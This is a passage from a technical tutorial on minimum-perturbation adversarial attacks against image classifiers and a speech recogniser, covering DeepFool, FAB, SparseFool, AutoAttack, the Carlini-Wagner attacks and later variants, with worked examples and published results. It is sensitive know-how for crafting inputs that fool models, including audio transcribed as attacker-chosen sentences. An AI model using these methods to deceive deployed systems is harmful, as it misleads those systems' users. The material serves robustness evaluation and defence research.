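In the earlier model with four inputs, the boundary with the target class is 1.18 away. The third class has a logit difference of 8 and a row difference of (1, 0, 3, −2), so its boundary is 8/√14 = 2.14 away. DeepFool therefore chooses the target class and takes the smallest L2 step, (1, 0.6, 0, 0.2). The factor of 1.02 raises input 1 to 1.02, which is outside the valid range, but the label still changes when input 1 is clipped to 1.

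For a linear model, if we ignore the box constraint, this single step is the shortest perturbation that reaches a decision boundary, because its length equals the distance to the nearest one. A neural network's boundaries are curved, so DeepFool repeats the calculation, but Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that it usually needed fewer than three iterations. With two classes, the procedure is Newton's method for finding where a function equals zero.

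Each DeepFool iteration requires the Jacobian rows of all the classes under consideration. The implementation in CleverHans, a library of attacks, therefore lets the user limit the number of classes, according to *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016). The report classifies DeepFool as untargeted only, because the attack selects the nearest class.

The original results are the average L2 size of the perturbation divided by the L2 size of the image. The last column is for the L-BFGS attack of Szegedy and colleagues, for which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reported no ImageNet results.

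| Network and data | DeepFool | FGSM | L-BFGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.20 | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 0.023 | 0.12 | 0.024 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.030 | 0.13 | 0.039 |
| CaffeNet, ImageNet | 0.0027 | 0.035 | – |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.0019 | 0.047 | – |

The comparison exaggerates DeepFool's lead over FGSM. FGSM is designed for L∞, and it had to use one ε for all images, large enough to fool the network on 90% of them. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used the L∞ version of DeepFool on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and measured perturbations in L∞, DeepFool's were only two to three times smaller than FGSM's. The figures are mainly of historical interest now, because later attacks have found adversarial examples closer to the original images.

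### Why DeepFool misses the nearest point

DeepFool has two weaknesses, and both appear in the two-input example. At (0, 0) the gap is 2 and the gradient has length √2, so DeepFool takes a step of length 1.41 to (1, 1). The gap there is −1, so the step has overshot the boundary, and the attack stops because the label has changed. The boundary on the same line is at (0.73, 0.73), a distance of 1.04 from the start.

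Shrinking the perturbation would fix the overshoot but not the direction. The nearest boundary point is (0.32, 0.89), at a distance of 0.95. The shortest path to a smooth boundary meets it at a right angle, but DeepFool never checks this. At (0.73, 0.73), the perturbation points along (1, 1), while the perpendicular to the boundary points along (1, 2.46).

In *SuperDeepFool*, Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023) found both problems in a real network trained on CIFAR-10. They could shrink DeepFool's perturbations to about 90% of their original length before the share that fooled the network fell sharply. The perturbations were also often far from perpendicular to the boundary. To fix this, they run DeepFool until the label changes, then keep only the part of the perturbation that is perpendicular to the boundary, and repeat both steps if the label changes back. This reduced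 the median L2 size from 0.15 to 0.10, but needed 32 gradient computations instead of 14.

The fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB), introduced by Croce and Hein (2019) in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, modifies DeepFool more extensively. It keeps DeepFool's flat approximation but finds the nearest point on it that also satisfies the box constraint, whereas DeepFool clips afterwards. FAB does this from both the current point and the original image, then moves to a weighted average of the two results. Including the result from the original image keeps the search from drifting away from that image.

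After the label changes, FAB also moves 10% of the way back towards the original image and resumes the search, so it can follow the boundary to closer points. A short search along the line to the original image then removes most of the remaining overshoot. In Croce and Hein's L2 tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, accuracy averaged over networks and budgets was 56.1% under DeepFool and 36.4% under FAB with 10 random restarts.

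### SparseFool, for changing few pixels

DeepFool's formula also works for L1, where the best step changes only the input with the largest derivative. *SparseFool* (Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2018) reports that this method fooled VGG-16 on almost every ImageNet image by changing an average of 0.037% of the pixels. But many of the new pixel values were outside the valid range, and after they were clipped, only 13% of the images still fooled the network.

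SparseFool therefore enforces the range during the search. It runs ordinary DeepFool to find a point on the boundary and computes the direction w perpendicular to the boundary there. It then changes the input with the largest entry in w just enough to reach the flat boundary. If that input hits its limit first, SparseFool moves on to the input with the next largest entry. If the image reaches the flat boundary and its label has not changed, SparseFool starts again from the current image with a new boundary point.

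On the model with four inputs, this procedure raises input 1 to its limit of 1 and then input 2 to 0.67. That is the smallest L0 step, and going slightly further changes the label. JSMA, by contrast, chose inputs 1 and 4 and failed. SparseFool also avoids JSMA's search over pairs, so it can attack large images. On four ImageNet networks, it succeeded on every image, changing a median of 0.14% to 0.29% of the pixels and taking 5 to 10 seconds per image. As a control, Modas and colleagues set a similar number of randomly chosen pixel values to 0 or 255, which fooled the networks on only 10% to 18% of images.

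On MNIST, SparseFool changed 1.66% of the pixels and JSMA changed 4.85%. This comparison somewhat favors SparseFool, because JSMA was given a random target class even though any wrong label counted as a success. SparseFool does not always find the sparsest perturbation. On CIFAR-10, it changed 1.07% to 1.27% of the pixels, while a much slower evolutionary search changed 0.15% to 0.2%.

### Automatic step sizes and a better loss

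PGD's result can depend heavily on its settings. In an extreme case from Croce and Hein's 2019 paper, a CIFAR-10 network kept 90.2% accuracy under PGD with the cross-entropy loss because its logits were so far apart that the computer rounded the gradient to zero. Dividing all the logits by a million changed none of the network's answers, but the same attack then reduced accuracy to 12.9%, or to 2.5% with a larger step size. FAB, which uses differences between logits and has no step size to tune, reduced accuracy to 0.3% without any rescaling.

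Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, address both problems. Their Auto-PGD (APGD) starts with a large step of 2ε and adds momentum, so each move keeps part of the previous one. At set checkpoints (after steps 22, 41, 57 and so on in a 100-step run), it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint increased the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving at the current step size. After each halving, the search resumes from the best point so far.

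They also replace the cross-entropy with the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

DLR = −(Z_y − largest other logit) / (Z₍₁₎ − Z₍₃₎)

where y is the correct class and Z₍₁₎ and Z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. The attack maximises this loss and succeeds when it rises above zero. In the model with four inputs, it starts at −7/8. Dividing every logit by 10 gives −0.7/0.8, which is the same value, so rescaling the logits cannot weaken the attack.

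The choice of loss mattered more than the step size. Croce and Hein compared APGD with the fixed-step version of PGD that most often performed best, using 43 defended networks under L∞. With the cross-entropy loss, average accuracy was 54.8% under PGD and 54.0% under APGD. Switching APGD to the logit-ratio loss lowered it to 48.5%.

### AutoAttack as the standard test

AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts the network as fooled on an image if any of them succeeds. Two are versions of APGD, one using the cross-entropy loss and the other a targeted form of the logit-ratio loss. The third is a targeted form of FAB, and the fourth is Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients. Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to 49 defended networks and, for all but one, found lower accuracy than the original papers had reported. Accuracy was more than 10 percentage points lower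 for 13 networks and more than 30 points lower for 8. Each attack except the targeted logit-ratio version failed badly on at least one network, which is a good reason to combine them.

AutoAttack was still the usual test in 2025 and 2026. It determines the ranking in RobustBench, the main public leaderboard of defended networks, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) calls it the leaderboard's standard tool. *VanillaBench* (2026), which studies how much defences reduce ordinary accuracy, takes its networks from RobustBench. Takahashi and colleagues ran AutoAttack, PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack.

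Some researchers run a reduced version to save computation. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB, cuts the steps from 100 to 40 and tests a quarter of the images. Its accuracies were about 0.5% higher than those on the leaderboard, a small error that could matter when two defences are nearly tied.

Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, and it should still be treated as one. Scionis and colleagues object that it does not show how close its result is to the worst case, and that users cannot trade accuracy against computation. Under L2, their combinations of minimum-norm attacks did at least as well as AutoAttack on 12 of 13 defences. The combinations used at most 4,000 forward and backward passes per image, compared with up to 7,566 for AutoAttack.

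### Between a single step and a full optimiser

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reported that, for one MNIST image, FGSM took 20 milliseconds, DeepFool 110 milliseconds and the L-BFGS attack more than 4 seconds. DeepFool's perturbations were still slightly smaller than those of L-BFGS, so more optimisation does not guarantee a better result.

PGD and DeepFool both solve a new linear approximation of the problem at each step. PGD limits the size of δ but does not minimise it, while DeepFool keeps each step short but does not minimise the total perturbation. A full optimiser includes both the size of δ and the logit gap in its objective, so it can keep shrinking the perturbation after the label has changed. FAB partly does this by repeatedly moving back towards the original image, and the Carlini-Wagner attack does it by minimising a single function over many steps.

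## The Carlini-Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner start from the constrained problem of Szegedy and colleagues, but let the distance D be L0, L2 or L∞. They replace the all-or-nothing condition C(x + δ) = t with a function f that changes gradually with the image and is at most zero exactly when the network outputs the target class t. The requirement f(x + δ) ≤ 0 can then become part of the quantity to minimise:

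minimise D(x, x + δ) + c · f(x + δ) subject to x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

A larger c gives more weight to reaching the target class. The L-BFGS attack has the same structure, with the cross-entropy as f. Carlini and Wagner's contribution was to test which f, c and method of enforcing the box constraint give the smallest perturbations.

### Choosing the function f

Carlini and Wagner compared seven candidates on 1,000 random MNIST instances. In the table, G is the logit gap and P is the probability gap, the largest probability of any other class minus the target class's probability. The function softplus(a) = log(1 + exp(a)) is a smooth version of max(a, 0). The results are for a random target class, and the mean covers only successful attacks.

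| | f | Mean L2 size | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cross-entropy for class t | 4.35 | 100% |
| 2 | max(P, 0) | 3.22 | 44% |
| 3 | softplus(P) − log 2 | 3.47 | 44% |
| 4 | max(0.5 − Fₜ, 0) | 4.03 | 55% |
| 5 | −log(2Fₜ), as probably intended | 3.58 | 100% |
| 6 | max(G, 0) | 3.47 | 100% |
| 7 | softplus(G) − log 2 | 3.53 | 100% |

Of the four candidates that always succeeded, the sixth, the logit gap, gave the smallest perturbations, and all three versions of the attack use it. The smooth version of the logit gap did slightly worse, probably because softplus keeps falling after the label has changed and so rewards a larger perturbation than necessary.

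The result for the cross-entropy is harder to interpret because two of the printed formulas contain errors. Minimising candidate 1 as printed would push the image away from the target class, and candidate 5 takes the logarithm of a number that is never positive. If candidate 5 should read −log(2Fₜ), it differs from the cross-entropy only by a constant. The two would then have the same gradient and should have performed about equally, but their means were 4.35 and 3.58. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against the cross-entropy, though it is good evidence against candidates 2 to 4.

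### Why probabilities make the search fail

As an image moves in a straight line towards an adversarial example, the target's logit rises almost linearly. Carlini and Wagner checked this on the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10 and found a correlation above 0.9. The softmax turns this nearly linear rise into an S-shaped curve, so the target's probability barely changes near the original image and rises steeply near the boundary.

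The small model with four inputs shows the effect on candidate 4. At the original input, the gradient of the target's probability is about 0.0009 times the row difference (5, 3, 0, 1). At the decision boundary, the factor is 0.25, about 270 times as large. Gradient descent on ‖δ‖₂² + c·f gets stuck close to the original input unless c is at least about 23, because the distance term soon outweighs the tiny gain in probability. Near the boundary, c = 1.6 would be enough, so any c large enough to get the search moving is more than ten times too large by the end.

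The mismatch is far worse in real networks. Carlini and Wagner measured an average gradient of 2⁻²⁰ around the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example, which is about 500,000 times larger. With candidate 4, the attack needed an average c of a million. When c is that large, the optimiser follows whichever route reduces f fastest, regardless of distance. The slope of the logit gap stays roughly constant, so one value of c works for the whole search.

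They apply the same explanation to the cross-entropy, but it doesn't fit, because the gradient of −log Fₜ is already large at the original image. In the small model, the gradient there is almost as long as the row difference.

Users can easily pass probabilities instead of logits to the attack by mistake. Carlini and Wagner therefore ask users of *nn robust attacks*, the code they released with the paper, to supply a model without its softmax.

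### Finding the constant c

On the small model, the L2 version of the attack minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · max(7 − g·δ, 0), with g = (5, 3, 0, 1)

While the gap is positive, the gradient of this expression is 2δ − c·g. It is zero at δ = (c/2)·g, a perturbation that reduces the gap by 17.5c.

| c | Minimiser δ | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | (0.5, 0.3, 0, 0.1) | 3.5 |
| 0.3 | (0.75, 0.45, 0, 0.15) | 1.75 |
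| 0.4 | (1, 0.6, 0, 0.2) | 0 |
| 1 | (1, 0.6, 0, 0.2) | 0 |

Below c = 0.4, the minimiser does not reach the boundary, so the attack fails. From c = 0.4 on, the minimiser is (1, 0.6, 0, 0.2), the smallest L2 perturbation that produces a tie. Increasing c further does not change it, because f is zero beyond the boundary and a longer perturbation would only increase the distance term.

The value of c matters more when the boundary is curved. In the earlier two-input example, where the gap is 2 − x₁ − x₂ − x₂², the smallest c that works is about 0.64. This gives a minimiser of (0.32, 0.89), the nearest boundary point, which DeepFool missed. With a very large c, small gradient steps follow the slope of the gap to (0.49, 0.83). That point is about 2% further away, and the search must then move along the boundary to find a closer one.

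Carlini and Wagner tried values of c from 0.01 to 100 on MNIST. The attack rarely succeeded when c was below 0.1. It always succeeded when c was above 1, but the perturbations grew. The smallest successful c gave a perturbation within 5% of the best one for 70% of images, and within 30% for 98%. The attack therefore uses binary search to find this value, raising c after a failure and lowering it after a success.

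No single value of c suits every image. In *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, 2018), the best c for MNIST images ranged from 2⁻¹¹ (about 0.0005) to 2⁵ (32). Adversarially trained networks often needed larger values. The attacker has to search for c separately for each image, which accounts for most of the computation.

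### Keeping pixels in range

Carlini and Wagner tried three ways to keep every pixel between 0 and 1. The first, projected gradient descent, clips the image after each step. This can work poorly with optimisers that use momentum, because the clipping changes the image between their steps. The second puts the clipping inside f, so the optimiser can move a pixel beyond 1 but the network still receives 1. The derivative for that pixel is then zero, so the optimiser may leave it there even if lowering it would help.

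The third method replaces the pixels with new variables w that can take any value:

xᵢ + δᵢ = ½ (tanh(wᵢ) + 1)

The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, so the pixel always stays between 0 and 1. For example, w = 0 gives a pixel of 0.5, w = 1 gives 0.88 and w = 3 gives 0.998. The L2 attack searches for the w that minimises

‖½(tanh(w) + 1) − x‖₂² + c · f(½(tanh(w) + 1))

A completely black or white pixel would need an infinite w, so the program scales the formula very slightly to keep w finite. Changing w also has little effect on pixels near either limit, since the derivative of a pixel's value p with respect to w is 2p(1 − p).

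The tanh change of variables became a hallmark of the attack but does not explain its strength. With the logit gap and a random target, plain projection gave a marginally smaller mean L2 size (3.41) than tanh (3.47), while clipping inside f gave 4.11. The choice mattered much more for max(P, 0), where projection raised the success rate from 44% to 74% but produced a mean L2 size of 15.06.

### Steps, restarts and rounding

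Carlini and Wagner minimise the objective with Adam, an optimiser that combines momentum with a separate step size for each variable. Ordinary gradient descent, with or without momentum, produced equally small perturbations but took much longer. To compare the loss functions, they ran 20 rounds of binary search over c, each with up to 10,000 Adam steps. They deliberately allowed more steps than most runs needed, since 92% of runs came within 5% of their best result in the first 1,000 steps.

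Gradient descent can still settle in a poor local minimum. To reduce this risk, the attack can restart from several random points in a ball around the original image. The ball's radius is the size of the smallest successful perturbation found so far.

The perturbations are often so small that the final rounding can undo them, which rarely happens with FGSM at ε = 0.1. The attack repairs images that rounding has spoiled by searching over single pixel values. This search never failed in the experiments, and all reported success rates are for rounded images.

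### Asking for a more confident error

An image on the boundary barely fools the network, and another network may still classify it correctly. The final form of f therefore includes a confidence parameter κ:

f(x′) = max(G(x′), −κ)

When κ = 0, f stops falling at the decision boundary, but with a positive κ it keeps falling until the target's logit exceeds all others by κ. On the small model, κ = 1 changes the solution from (1, 0.6, 0, 0.2) to (1, 0.9, 0, 0.3) and increases its L2 size from 1.18 to 1.38. The target class is then about 2.7 times as probable as the source class.

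The extra confidence helps adversarial examples transfer, so that an image made for one network also fools another. Carlini and Wagner trained two MNIST networks on separate halves of the training data and attacked one of them. As κ increased from 0 to 20, the share of adversarial images that also fooled the other network rose roughly linearly to almost 100%. Transfer to a network trained with defensive distillation required κ = 40. An attacker who can't see a network's weights can therefore train a substitute and attack the substitute with a high κ.

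### The L0 version

The number of changed pixels jumps from one whole number to the next, so it has no useful gradient. The L0 version uses the L2 attack to find out which pixels it can do without:

1. Run the L2 attack on the pixels that are still free to change, which at first means all of them.
2. If the attack fails, return the previous solution.
3. If it succeeds, multiply each pixel's change by the derivative of f with respect to that pixel. The size of the product estimates how much the pixel contributed to closing the gap.
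4. Freeze the pixel with the smallest contribution at its original value and return to step 1.

On the small model, this procedure takes four rounds.

| Round | Free inputs | L2 solution | Contributions to closing the gap | Input frozen next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | (1, 0.6, 0, 0.2) | 5, 1.8, 0, 0.2 | 3 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 4 | (1, 0.6, 0, 0.2) | 5, 1.8, 0.2 | 4 |
| 3 | 1, 2 | (1, 0.67, 0, 0) | 5, 2 | 2 |
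| 4 | 1 | None | At most 5 of the 7 needed | – |

The attack returns (1, 0.67, 0, 0), the smallest possible L0 perturbation, on a model where JSMA failed. It doesn't always find the smallest set of pixels, because it never unfreezes a pixel. It guarantees only that the L2 attack failed when one more pixel was frozen.

Freezing the pixel with the smallest change, regardless of its derivative, is simpler, but it made the L0 size 1.5 times as large. A pixel that has changed only a little can still matter if the network is very sensitive to it.

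Running a complete L2 attack for every frozen pixel would take too long, so each round starts from the previous round's solution. The attack also starts with a very small c and doubles it until the L2 attack succeeds, which is simpler than the binary search it replaces. Carlini's (2016) program for this version, *l0_attack.py*, saves further time by freezing several unimportant pixels at once. If all 784 pixels of an MNIST image have changed, it can freeze up to nine in one round. With these shortcuts, the L0 version is about as fast as a single L2 run on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but it remains much slower on ImageNet.

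### The L∞ version

The L∞ size has a nonzero gradient only for the pixel with the largest change. Suppose two pixels have changed by 0.50 and 0.49. The distance term reduces the first change but doesn't stop f from increasing the second. After one step the second may be larger, and the roles reverse. Carlini and Wagner found that gradient descent swings back and forth like this and makes almost no progress.

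Their solution is to penalise every change above a threshold τ:

minimise c · f(x + δ) + Σᵢ max(|δᵢ| − τ, 0)

The threshold τ starts at 1. If the attack finds a solution in which every change is below τ, it multiplies τ by 0.9 and continues from that solution. Otherwise it stops. As in the L0 version, c starts very small and doubles after each failure.

On the small model, τ takes the values 1, 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729. Changes of up to 0.81 can reduce the gap by 7.29, which is enough, but changes of up to 0.729 can reduce it by only 6.56. The attack therefore ends with an L∞ size of at most 0.81, close to the minimum of 0.78. Reducing τ by 10% at a time limits the attack's precision. A factor closer to 1 would give a more precise result but require more rounds.

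### Fooling a speech recogniser

The method needs only a measure of distance and a model with usable gradients, so it also works on inputs other than images. Carlini and Wagner (2018) used it in *Audio Adversarial Examples* to make the speech-recognition network DeepSpeech transcribe recordings as sentences of their choice.

DeepSpeech splits a recording into 50 frames per second and computes a probability for every character in each frame, including a special blank. It then merges repeated characters and removes the blanks, so "a, a, b, blank, blank, b" becomes "abb". Many character sequences can produce the same sentence, so there is no single logit gap for the whole sentence. The attack therefore used the network's training loss as f, which is the negative logarithm of the total probability of all sequences that produce the target sentence.

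Loudness depends on the highest peak in a recording, so minimising it poses the same difficulty as minimising the L∞ size. The attack instead minimises ‖δ‖₂² + c·f while keeping the perturbation's peak below a limit, and lowers the limit each time it succeeds. Carlini and Wagner tested it on 100 recordings, with ten wrong target sentences for each. Every attack succeeded, and the perturbation was on average 31 decibels quieter than the recording, so its peak was about 1/35 as high. Each attack took about an hour on a single graphics processor.

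A second stage made the perturbation quieter still. If the network already transcribes the audio as "ABCX" and the target is "ABCD", the training loss keeps strengthening A, B and C even though only the X has to change. The second stage keeps the sequence of characters that the first attack found and applies a gap loss to each frame, which drops to zero once the right character is the most probable. Each character also has its own constant c, so a difficult character can have a high value without raising the others. The average perturbation fell to 38 decibels below the recording. But these quieter examples work reliably only when the recogniser picks the most probable character in each frame. With a more thorough decoding method, the transcription was often close to the target but not identical.

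The attack could also make the network transcribe classical music as speech, with perturbations about 20 decibels quieter than the music, or transcribe speech as silence. All these results are for sound files fed directly to the network. *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Qin, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) reports that people could easily hear such perturbations, and that the perturbations stopped working when played through the air. The attack in that paper hides the perturbation under louder sounds that mask it for human listeners. The paper also describes perturbations that still worked after simulated room distortions.

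### Later attacks that change the distance term

Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *EAD*, keep the logit-gap loss and add an L1 term:

minimise c · f(x + δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂²

With β = 0, this elastic-net attack solves the same problem as the L2 Carlini-Wagner attack. A larger β favours perturbations that change fewer pixels. On the small model, any β of at least 2/3 removes input 4 from the solution and gives (1, 0.67, 0, 0), the same answer as the L0 version. Chen and colleagues found that β had almost no effect with the tanh variables. Instead, after each gradient step, they reset every pixel that has moved by at most β to its original value and move the others back towards it by β. This sets unimportant changes to exactly zero, which ordinary gradient descent rarely does.

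*σ-zero* (2024) makes the L0 size itself smooth. It replaces the count of changed inputs with

Σᵢ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ)

where σ is a small positive number. An unchanged input adds 0 and a clearly changed one adds almost 1. For δ = (1, 0.6, 0, 0.2) and σ = 0.01, the sum is 2.76, against a true count of 3. Gradient descent can reduce this sum directly, without freezing pixels one by one.

### Later attacks that avoid the search for c

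The decoupled direction and norm attack (DDN) of Rony and colleagues has no constant c. At each step it moves along the gradient of the cross-entropy and then rescales the perturbation to length ε, so the gradient determines only the direction. If the image fools the network, ε shrinks by 5%; if not, it grows by 5%. On the small model, ε starts at 1 and grows to 1.05, 1.10, 1.16 and 1.22, where the label changes. It then oscillates around the minimum of 1.18. One increase and one decrease together shrink ε by 0.25%, so the attack tests slightly smaller perturbations with each such pair.

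This took much less computation. On an undefended MNIST network, DDN reached a median L2 perturbation size of 1.45 with 100 gradients per image, while the Carlini-Wagner attack reached 1.41 with about 54,000. On ImageNet, DDN took under 10 minutes for 1,000 images and the Carlini-Wagner attack took over 35 hours. DDN's perturbations were also smaller there, with a median of 0.32 instead of 0.40, although it failed on 0.4% of the images. When Rony and colleagues limited the Carlini-Wagner attack to 100 steps with a fixed c, it reached the hardest MNIST target for only 31.7% of images, while DDN always succeeded in 100 steps.

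*Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (Rony, Granger and colleagues, 2020) keeps a weighted penalty but adjusts its weight at every step instead of restarting the attack for each c. The weight rises while the network still gives the correct label and falls once the label has changed. With the plain logit gap as the penalty, the weight would settle at 0.4 on the small model, the value the binary search has to find. The attack instead uses a logit ratio similar to the one in AutoAttack. Abrupt changes in the weight made the search unstable, so the attack averages the weight over recent steps. On one MNIST image, this averaging reduced the final L2 size from 2.13 to 1.71.

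The fast minimum-norm attack (FMN), from *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, extends DDN's idea to L0, L1, L2 and L∞. Until it first succeeds, it estimates the necessary ε by dividing the logit gap by the size of the gradient and adding the current perturbation size. On the small model, the first estimates for L2 and L∞ are exactly right. FMN then takes a gradient step and projects the result back to within ε. DDN forces every perturbation to have length ε, but FMN also allows shorter ones, which makes it easier to explore when only a few inputs may change. The later *HO-FMN* (2024) starts with no limit on ε so that the attack can explore freely.

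The following L2 results come from the augmented Lagrangian paper. Each median is a geometric mean over three networks, one undefended and two adversarially trained. The last row shows a fixed-budget attack, which Rony and colleagues ran repeatedly to find the smallest ε at which it succeeded.

| Attack | Forward passes, CIFAR-10 | Median L2, CIFAR-10 | Forward passes, ImageNet | Median L2, ImageNet |
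|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | 7,976 | 0.40 | 7,248 | 0.57 |
| DDN | 1,000 | 0.42 | 1,000 | 0.50 |
| FMN | 1,000 | 0.40 | 1,000 | 0.36 |
| Augmented Lagrangian | 1,000 | 0.38 | 1,000 | 0.35 |
| Targeted Auto-PGD | 5,345 | 0.38 | 6,096 | 0.34 |

The main advantage of the newer attacks is speed on CIFAR-10, and on ImageNet they also find clearly smaller perturbations. The Carlini-Wagner attack did worst on one robustly trained MNIST network, where it succeeded on only 3% of images, while the augmented Lagrangian attack succeeded on every image. Giving the Carlini-Wagner attack ten times as many steps hardly changed its overall success rate on MNIST, so the failure was not simply due to a lack of computation.

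The original objective is still easy to adapt, because an attacker can substitute any differentiable distance. Rony and colleagues tried this with LPIPS, which compares images by the activations they produce inside a network and matches human perception better than L2. On CIFAR-10, the Carlini-Wagner version found smaller perturbations than their own attack (0.0047 against 0.0060), but it needed more than six times as many passes.

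The inventors of the newer attacks made most of these comparisons themselves. Cinà and colleagues warn that papers introducing new attacks often compare them with older ones using different settings and numbers of passes, which can favour the new method. They also found errors in published code that kept many attacks from finding better solutions, or from running at all.

No single attack finds the smallest perturbation for every image. On Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network, the median L2 size of the perturbations was 2.11 for the Carlini-Wagner attack and 1.90 for DDN. Taking the smallest perturbation for each image from these two attacks and DeepFool reduced the median to 1.83. Scionis and colleagues built combinations in which some attacks run for only 100 to 200 passes, because longer runs rarely improve their results.

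## How the saliency map and Carlini-Wagner attacks are related and compare

The saliency map attack (JSMA) and the Carlini-Wagner attack both use a network's logits and the rows of its Jacobian. They differ in how they combine the rows and how they search for a perturbation.

### Adding derivatives or multiplying them

Let s be the class with the highest logit apart from the target class t. While s is ahead, the Carlini-Wagner loss f equals the logit gap Zₛ − Zₜ, so the direction that reduces it fastest is a difference of two rows:

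−∇f = Jₜ − Jₛ

JSMA also uses the target row, but combines it with the sum of all the other rows. Its score for input i is αᵢ · |βᵢ|, where αᵢ is the input's entry in the target row and βᵢ is its entry in that sum. If there are only two classes, β is the entry in row s, so both attacks use the same two numbers. The Carlini-Wagner direction adds α and |β|, while JSMA multiplies them, which favours inputs for which the two are similar. An input with α = 6 and β = −1 closes the gap by 7 and has a JSMA score of 6, while one with α = 3 and β = −3 closes it by 6 and has a score of 9.

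With more than two classes, the attacks also weight the non-target classes differently. The Carlini-Wagner loss counts only the non-target class with the highest score, and its gradient uses a different row of the Jacobian when another class becomes the highest. JSMA gives every non-target class the same weight, however unlikely it is.

JSMA's product score can also change when the softmax probabilities stay the same. Adding the same quantity to every logit, even a quantity that depends on the input, leaves the probabilities unchanged but adds the same vector to every row of the Jacobian. That vector cancels in Jₜ − Jₛ but not in JSMA's score. In the small model with four inputs, for example, subtracting twice the value of input 2 from all three logits changes neither the probabilities nor the steps of the Carlini-Wagner attack. But for inputs 1 and 2, α falls from 7 to 5 and β falls from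 −1 to −5, which raises their score from 7 to 25. This exceeds the score of 20 for inputs 1 and 4, so JSMA now picks the right pair and succeeds where it failed before. Two networks with identical output probabilities can therefore differ in how well they resist JSMA. The version of JSMA that differentiates probabilities avoids this problem.

### Growing a set of inputs or shrinking it

The L2 version of the Carlini-Wagner attack also has a distance term. Leaving aside the tanh variables, each step follows

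c · (Jₜ − Jₛ) − 2δ

The second part pulls every changed input back towards its original value, and pulls harder the further the input has moved. An input that no longer helps enough therefore returns to that value. JSMA has no such term, so on the small model it could not undo its first step, which raised input 4.

The L0 version is less flexible, because it never unfreezes a pixel. Carlini and Wagner contrast it with JSMA, which starts with an empty set of changed pixels and adds to it, while their attack starts with all pixels and removes them. Both searches are greedy, but the L0 attack uses better information, because it measures each pixel's contribution at an image that already fools the network, whereas JSMA has to make its first choices at the original image.

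The earlier example with two inputs, where the gap is 2 − x₁ − x₂ − x₂², shows why this matters. At the original point (0, 0), both inputs close the gap at a rate of 1, so the derivatives don't distinguish them. But raising input 2 alone to 1 reaches the boundary, while input 1 alone would have to rise to 2. The shrinking attack starts from the L2 solution (0.32, 0.89), where the estimated contributions are about 0.3 and 2.5, so it freezes input 1 and finds the solution that changes only input 2.

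JSMA also stops as soon as the label changes. With full-size steps, it always changes an even number of inputs, and it never checks whether it could restore one of them and still succeed. The Carlini-Wagner attack keeps removing pixels from the set it may change until it can no longer succeed.

Stopping early is a disadvantage when the adversarial example has to fool a second network. The Carlini-Wagner attack has the confidence parameter κ for this purpose, but JSMA has no equivalent. When Combey and colleagues attacked a traffic-sign classifier through a substitute network, they therefore made JSMA keep changing each image after the substitute's label had changed, until it had altered a fixed share of the image. With a non-targeted JSMA, 43% of the images fooled the original classifier when that share was 1%, and 72% did when it was 5%.

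JSMA with full-size steps pushes each chosen pixel to its limit in a direction fixed in advance, whereas the Carlini-Wagner attack can brighten one pixel, darken another and leave a third at an intermediate value. Pixels at their limit never need rounding. Pushing them that far adds nothing to the L0 distance, which only counts changed pixels, but it makes the L2 distance large. Combey and colleagues measured a mean L2 distance of 2.93 on CIFAR-10 for an improved, non-targeted JSMA. Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack needed 0.17 for the easiest target class, although on a different network.

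### The comparison of 2017

Carlini and Wagner compared their attacks with earlier ones on the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10. Their networks had test accuracies of 99.5% and 80%. The first table gives the mean number of inputs changed.

| | MNIST, easiest target | MNIST, random | MNIST, hardest | CIFAR-10, easiest target | CIFAR-10, random | CIFAR-10, hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
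| Carlini-Wagner L0 | 8.5 | 16 | 33 | 5.9 | 13 | 24 |
| JSMA, logits | 20 | 56 | 180 | 20 | 58 | 150 |
| JSMA, probabilities | 17 | 45 | 100 | 25 | 110 | 240 |

JSMA failed only for the hardest MNIST targets, where its logit version succeeded on 98% of images. But for random targets, JSMA changed about three times as many inputs on MNIST as the Carlini-Wagner attack did, and four to nine times as many on CIFAR-10.

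The results for the other two measures follow, with success rates in brackets where they fell below 100%. DeepFool has no targeted version, so it appears only under the easiest target.

| | MNIST, easiest target | MNIST, random | MNIST, hardest | CIFAR-10, easiest target | CIFAR-10, random | CIFAR-10, hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner L2 | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
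| DeepFool, L2 | 2.11 | – | – | 0.85 | – | – |
| Carlini-Wagner L∞ | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.0092 | 0.013 | 0.019 |
| Iterated sign steps, L∞ | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.0078 | 0.014 | 0.023 |
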